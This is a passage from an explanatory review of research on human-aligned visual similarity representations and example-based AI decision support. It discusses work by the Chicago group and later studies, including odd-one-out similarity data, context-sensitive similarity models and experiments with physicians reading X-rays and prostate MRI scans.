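Similarity judgments can also be biased. If people compare X-rays mostly from patients of one sex or racial group, the representation may work less well for others. The researchers recommend checking how the judgments were collected. They also warn again that persuasive support may lead people to rely too much on the model.

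The researchers say they ultimately want to help experts, and they expect the human-compatible representation to keep its advantage over the label-only one. Their simulation offers some support for this, since the method helped most when the person's sense of similarity suited the task, as a radiologist's presumably does. But a radiologist can already read many X-rays without help, so examples have less room to improve accuracy. Experts may also disagree with a label for good reasons, and filtering would discard some of those judgments. The 2022 studies included no clinicians, but other researchers included them in later work on similar cases.

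## Human-aligned representations and similar-case support since 2023

Since 2023, researchers have mostly worked separately on the two things the Chicago paper combined. Some have brought image representations closer to human judgments, usually to build better vision models. Others have studied how people, including doctors, make decisions when shown examples.

### Accurate networks still disagree with people

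Liu and colleagues illustrated the mismatch between accurate networks and human perception with a single picture. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), presented at the same conference, measured this mismatch across many networks. It used the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Martin Hebart and colleagues had collected 1.46 million such answers from 5,301 crowdworkers, covering 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar representations and took the third as the network's answer. People often disagree on this task, so even a perfect model could match only about 67% of the answers, while guessing would match 33%.

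Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.099) between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and how well it matched people's similarity judgments. More accurate networks were better only at a version of the task where category labels determined the answer. Similarly, the network in the Chicago simulation learned little about which pictures looked alike from triplets derived from labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that a network's size and design mattered much less than its training data and objective, which supports the Chicago lab's decision to change the objective.

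They could also improve the match without retraining a network, by fitting a linear transformation of its representation to the human answers. In a 2023 follow-up, much the same team found that doing this naively damages local structure, meaning the relations between pictures that are close together. They proposed a transformation that preserves it. This matters for case-based decision support because finding a nearest neighbour depends entirely on those relations.

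### Stretching a small set of judgments

The next step was to apply the human data on a much larger scale. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025, used one model to teach others:

1. They fitted a large vision model, the teacher, to Hebart's odd-one-out data, including how uncertain people were. It matched 61.7% of the answers in the test data.
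2. They grouped ImageNet pictures by the teacher's representation and drew new triplets from the groups, usually two related pictures and one less related.
3. The teacher gave each picture in a triplet a probability of being the odd one out.
4. They trained other networks to reproduce these probabilities.

The researchers tested the results against new human judgments collected at several levels of detail. On comparisons between broadly different things, the networks matched people's majority answer 36% to 57% of the time before this training and 66% to 69% afterwards. On fine distinctions within a category, most started between 46% and 58%, and they ended between 59% and 63%. The training also helped with ordinary vision tasks. When a classifier learned from only one labelled picture per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons.

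This work aims to make general-purpose vision models more robust and does not build on the Chicago method. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to help people with one decision at a time and used only a few thousand judgments per task. The newer method's largest gains came from broad distinctions, such as animals against other things, which do not help someone tell a butterfly from a moth. But the teacher model is attractive for medicine, where expert judgments are expensive. A few thousand answers from radiologists might train one to label many more triplets, although it would also spread any mistakes in those answers.

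### Does similarity depend on context?

Liu and colleagues learn one fixed distance for each task. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky objected to describing similarity this way. He pointed to evidence that people's similarity judgments are asymmetric, which Attarian and colleagues later modelled, and that they change with context, whereas the distance between two fixed points does not. In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can still describe human judgments very well if the weight of each dimension can change with context.

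Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model that changes the weights in this way. In one of their examples, the three pictures are a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. Beside a picture of a deer, however, a person picked the canoe, because the dog and the cart both show animals. The new model also picks the canoe. It computes the similarity of pictures i and j in the context of picture c as

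s(i, j | c) = zᵢᵀ A꜀ zⱼ

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the representations of the two pictures after a learned adjustment, and A꜀ is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context picture. Attarian and colleagues had used a similar formula in 2020, but with the same table for every comparison. Here each picture has 768 numbers, and the context selects at most 32 directions in which to compare them.

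Born and colleagues trained the model on about a million triplets and tested it on another 125,710. They started from several networks, including some that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already aligned with human judgments. One of these, a version of the vision model DINOv2, matched 57.7% of the human choices. A fixed adjustment raised this to 59.8%, and adding the context raised it to 68.7%. The gain from context was about seven to ten percentage points for every network they tried.

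This gain probably does not come entirely from similarity changing with context. The data come from Roads and Love's ImageNet collection of similarity judgments, in which people picked, from eight pictures, the two most similar to a central one. Born and colleagues treated the central picture as the context, grouped the two chosen pictures with one the person had not chosen, and counted the unchosen picture as the odd one out. They acknowledge that nobody had asked whether the two chosen pictures resembled each other.

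The correct answer is therefore always the picture that the person found less similar to the central one. A model with a fixed distance could often find it by measuring how far each of the three pictures is from the central picture, as the Chicago method does with its reference image. But the fixed model in this comparison is not given the central picture, and Born and colleagues report no fixed model that is. Their result does not show how much a changing distance would add to the Chicago method, which they do not cite.

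The objection may matter more outside the laboratory. The Chicago participants only had to tell butterflies from moths or healthy lungs from lungs with pneumonia, so the context hardly varied. A radiologist looking for a broken rib attends to different parts of an X-ray than one looking for pneumonia, so two X-rays could be similar for one task but not the other. A decision aid that supports both tasks would probably need a different distance measure for each.

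The new model also doesn't account for the asymmetry Tversky described, because swapping i and j in its formula gives the same result. Born and colleagues expect asymmetry to matter when people compare images with a reference, and comparing past cases with a new one is a task of this kind.

### Which past cases count towards a prediction?

In the 2024 dissertation, Liu concedes that typical images and nearest neighbours are "hardly an explanation for the decision making process". This weakens the argument for using similar cases as justification, a use the 2023 paper described.

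Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, offer a way to calculate how much each training case counts. They approach the problem through case-based decision theory, an economic theory in which people judge an action by how it turned out in similar past situations. They take a trained network's representation and fit a simple linear score for each possible decision a. They then show that this score equals a sum over past cases:

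score(x, a) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) · rᵢ(a)

Here rᵢ(a) is the return from decision a in past case i. For classification, it could be 1 if the case has label a and 0 otherwise. The weight αᵢ(x) depends on the representations of case i and the new case x. Case i contributes αᵢ(x)rᵢ(a) to the score.

This can be read as an account of the network's decision only under two conditions. The fitted weights can be negative, and negative weights don't represent relevance as the theory defines it, so the weights must not be negative. The fitted score must also lead to the same decision as the network. Yan and colleagues prove that it does whenever the winning decision leads by more than twice the largest difference between the fitted and original scores.

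The case with the largest weight may not be the nearest neighbour, because the weight is not a straight-line distance. A human-compatible representation could therefore retrieve an X-ray that looks very similar to the patient's but contributes little to the prediction. An honest justification would need a past case that both looks similar and contributes substantially to the prediction, but the Chicago training objective directly rewards only the similarity.

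### How people use examples

Participants in the Chicago study were told to choose the label of the more similar example. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) let people reason freely and asked them to think aloud. (The first author is Valerie Chen of Carnegie Mellon University, not Chacha Chen of the Chicago paper.) The study drew on other work by the Chicago lab, including a theory of how people use intuition to interpret explanations.

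Most of the 26 participants had experience with machine learning. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with a model's prediction. For eight of the cases, they also saw the two most similar training cases, each with its true label and the model's prediction for it. For the other eight, they saw how much each feature or word had influenced the prediction.

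| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone, on these cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with prediction and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with prediction and similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People who saw similar cases did better than people without them and better than the model alone. They also did better than they would have by copying the nearest case's true label, which would have been right 63% of the time for income and 60% for profession. Examples can evidently help even when the nearest one has a different label from the case being decided, because people think about how the cases differ.

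Much of the benefit seems to have come from people seeing the model's mistakes. In the counts Chen and colleagues report, people made the right decision in 20 of 23 cases when the model was wrong about the new case and both similar cases, but in only 9 of 33 when it was wrong about the new case and right about both similar cases. Neutral support hides the model's predictions, so people can't see the mistakes that would warn them.

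The advantage over the model also depends on the choice of cases. Chen and colleagues deliberately included many of the model's errors. Its usual accuracy was 80.8% for income and 75.4% for profession. If the model had been right at those rates in the study, and people's accuracy on its right and wrong predictions had each stayed the same, people would have scored about 81% and 76% with the similar cases, no better than the model alone. The researchers call their numerical results exploratory.

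### Physicians with example X-rays

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, come closer to the medical use envisioned in the Chicago paper. They gave 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, 12 chest X-rays each, with 14 possible diagnoses. For three X-rays, the physician saw the AI's diagnosis and four images that other physicians had confirmed as showing that condition. The researchers call this 2-factor retrieval because the AI must find suitable images and the physician must recognise the resemblance. For the other nine, the physician saw the AI's diagnosis with a heat map of the regions that influenced it, saw the diagnosis alone, or had no help. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the AI was right on two thirds of them.

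The last column of the table combines the two published accuracy figures in that proportion.

| Help shown | AI right | AI wrong | All X-rays, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Diagnosis and example images | 69% | 27% | 55% |

Solomon and colleagues describe the accuracy with example images as 70% overall, but this is the figure for X-rays that the AI diagnosed correctly. On those X-rays, physicians were five points more accurate with example images than with the AI's diagnosis alone, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (57% to 81% and 51% to 76%). Most of the improvement over no help came from the diagnosis. The AI's own accuracy across all the study's X-rays was 67%, higher than the physicians' estimated overall accuracy in any condition.

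On X-rays the AI diagnosed correctly, radiologists scored about 65% with example images and 60% with the AI's diagnosis alone. Each radiologist saw only about two of these X-rays in each condition, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the result doesn't suggest that examples are useless to specialists.

The study provides little evidence on whether human-compatible representations would help physicians. The example images were chosen because they were typical of the predicted condition, not because they were similar to the patient's X-ray. Physicians also saw examples of only the predicted diagnosis, so when it was wrong, they had no image of the correct diagnosis for comparison. Neutral support would have provided one. Solomon and colleagues cite Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews but not the Chicago paper.

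### What the Chicago researchers did next

In a later chapter of the dissertation, Liu moved from supporting people's decisions to teaching people how to make them. Simulated students had to tell two bird species apart. Each student was a simple classifier whose only information about a bird was a few descriptive concepts, such as a visible attribute of its plumage. An algorithm chose the concepts, then the training pictures that showed them most clearly.

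The algorithm's pictures seldom taught better than pictures chosen by simpler methods. Liu compared them with random pictures and with pictures from the centre of each cluster of similar images, in 48 comparisons across different settings. The algorithm won at least half of the bird tasks in only seven of the 48 comparisons. Liu suggests that the simpler methods better covered the variety within a species. This explanation resembles the concern in the 2023 paper that the closest examples give people a distorted view of a class.

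In the dissertation's final chapter, Liu writes that this kind of teaching can improve human performance, but no people took part in the teaching experiments. Liu also proposes adapting decision support to the task, which would be a considerable change from neutral support. The adapted support would encourage people to rely on an AI system when it performs well and on their own intuition when it does not.

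Several of the paper's researchers later worked with experts, but did not show them similar cases. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to look for significant prostate cancer in MRI scans. In the first experiment, each radiologist diagnosed 75 patients, saw the AI's answer and an outline of any suspected tumour, and then gave a final diagnosis. In the second, at least 30 days later, the radiologists learned how well they and the AI had done, then diagnosed 100 patients, 50 of them from the first experiment, seeing the AI's answer from the start.

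In the first experiment, the radiologists were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis in only about a fifth of cases. In the second experiment, the radiologists were right 69.6% of the time and the AI 76.0%. The radiologists' accuracy rose mostly because the patients were different. On the 50 patients included in both experiments, their accuracy with the AI was 65.7% in the first and 64.7% in the second.

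In the first experiment, the majority vote of the radiologists who had seen the AI's answers was right for 55 of the 75 patients, three more than the AI. Chen and colleagues report this improvement as statistically significant, but they tested it by drawing samples of 400 from far fewer patients, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In the second experiment, the majority vote was right for one fewer patient than the AI.

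These results strengthen the case for helping experts, because radiologists who are right 63% of the time have plenty of room to improve. The high accuracy one might expect on easier X-rays is therefore not a general obstacle. But a specialist's sense of which scans look alike may be a poor guide to a diagnosis this difficult, and in the Chicago simulation the method helped little when that was the case. The radiologists' reluctance to change their minds is a further problem for any aid shown after the first diagnosis. Similar cases might persuade them where a prediction alone did not, but neither this study nor the one by Solomon and colleagues tested that with a human-compatible representation.

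Chacha Chen's doctoral dissertation, *Human-AI Decision Making with Case Studies in Radiology* (Chen, 2025), extends the prostate study. Chen estimates that someone who ideally combined the radiologists' and the AI's judgments would do at least as well as the AI alone, so the radiologists' answers may contain useful information that the AI lacks. Its other experiments concern how well language models write radiology reports and how to grade them, and it has no chapter on similar cases.
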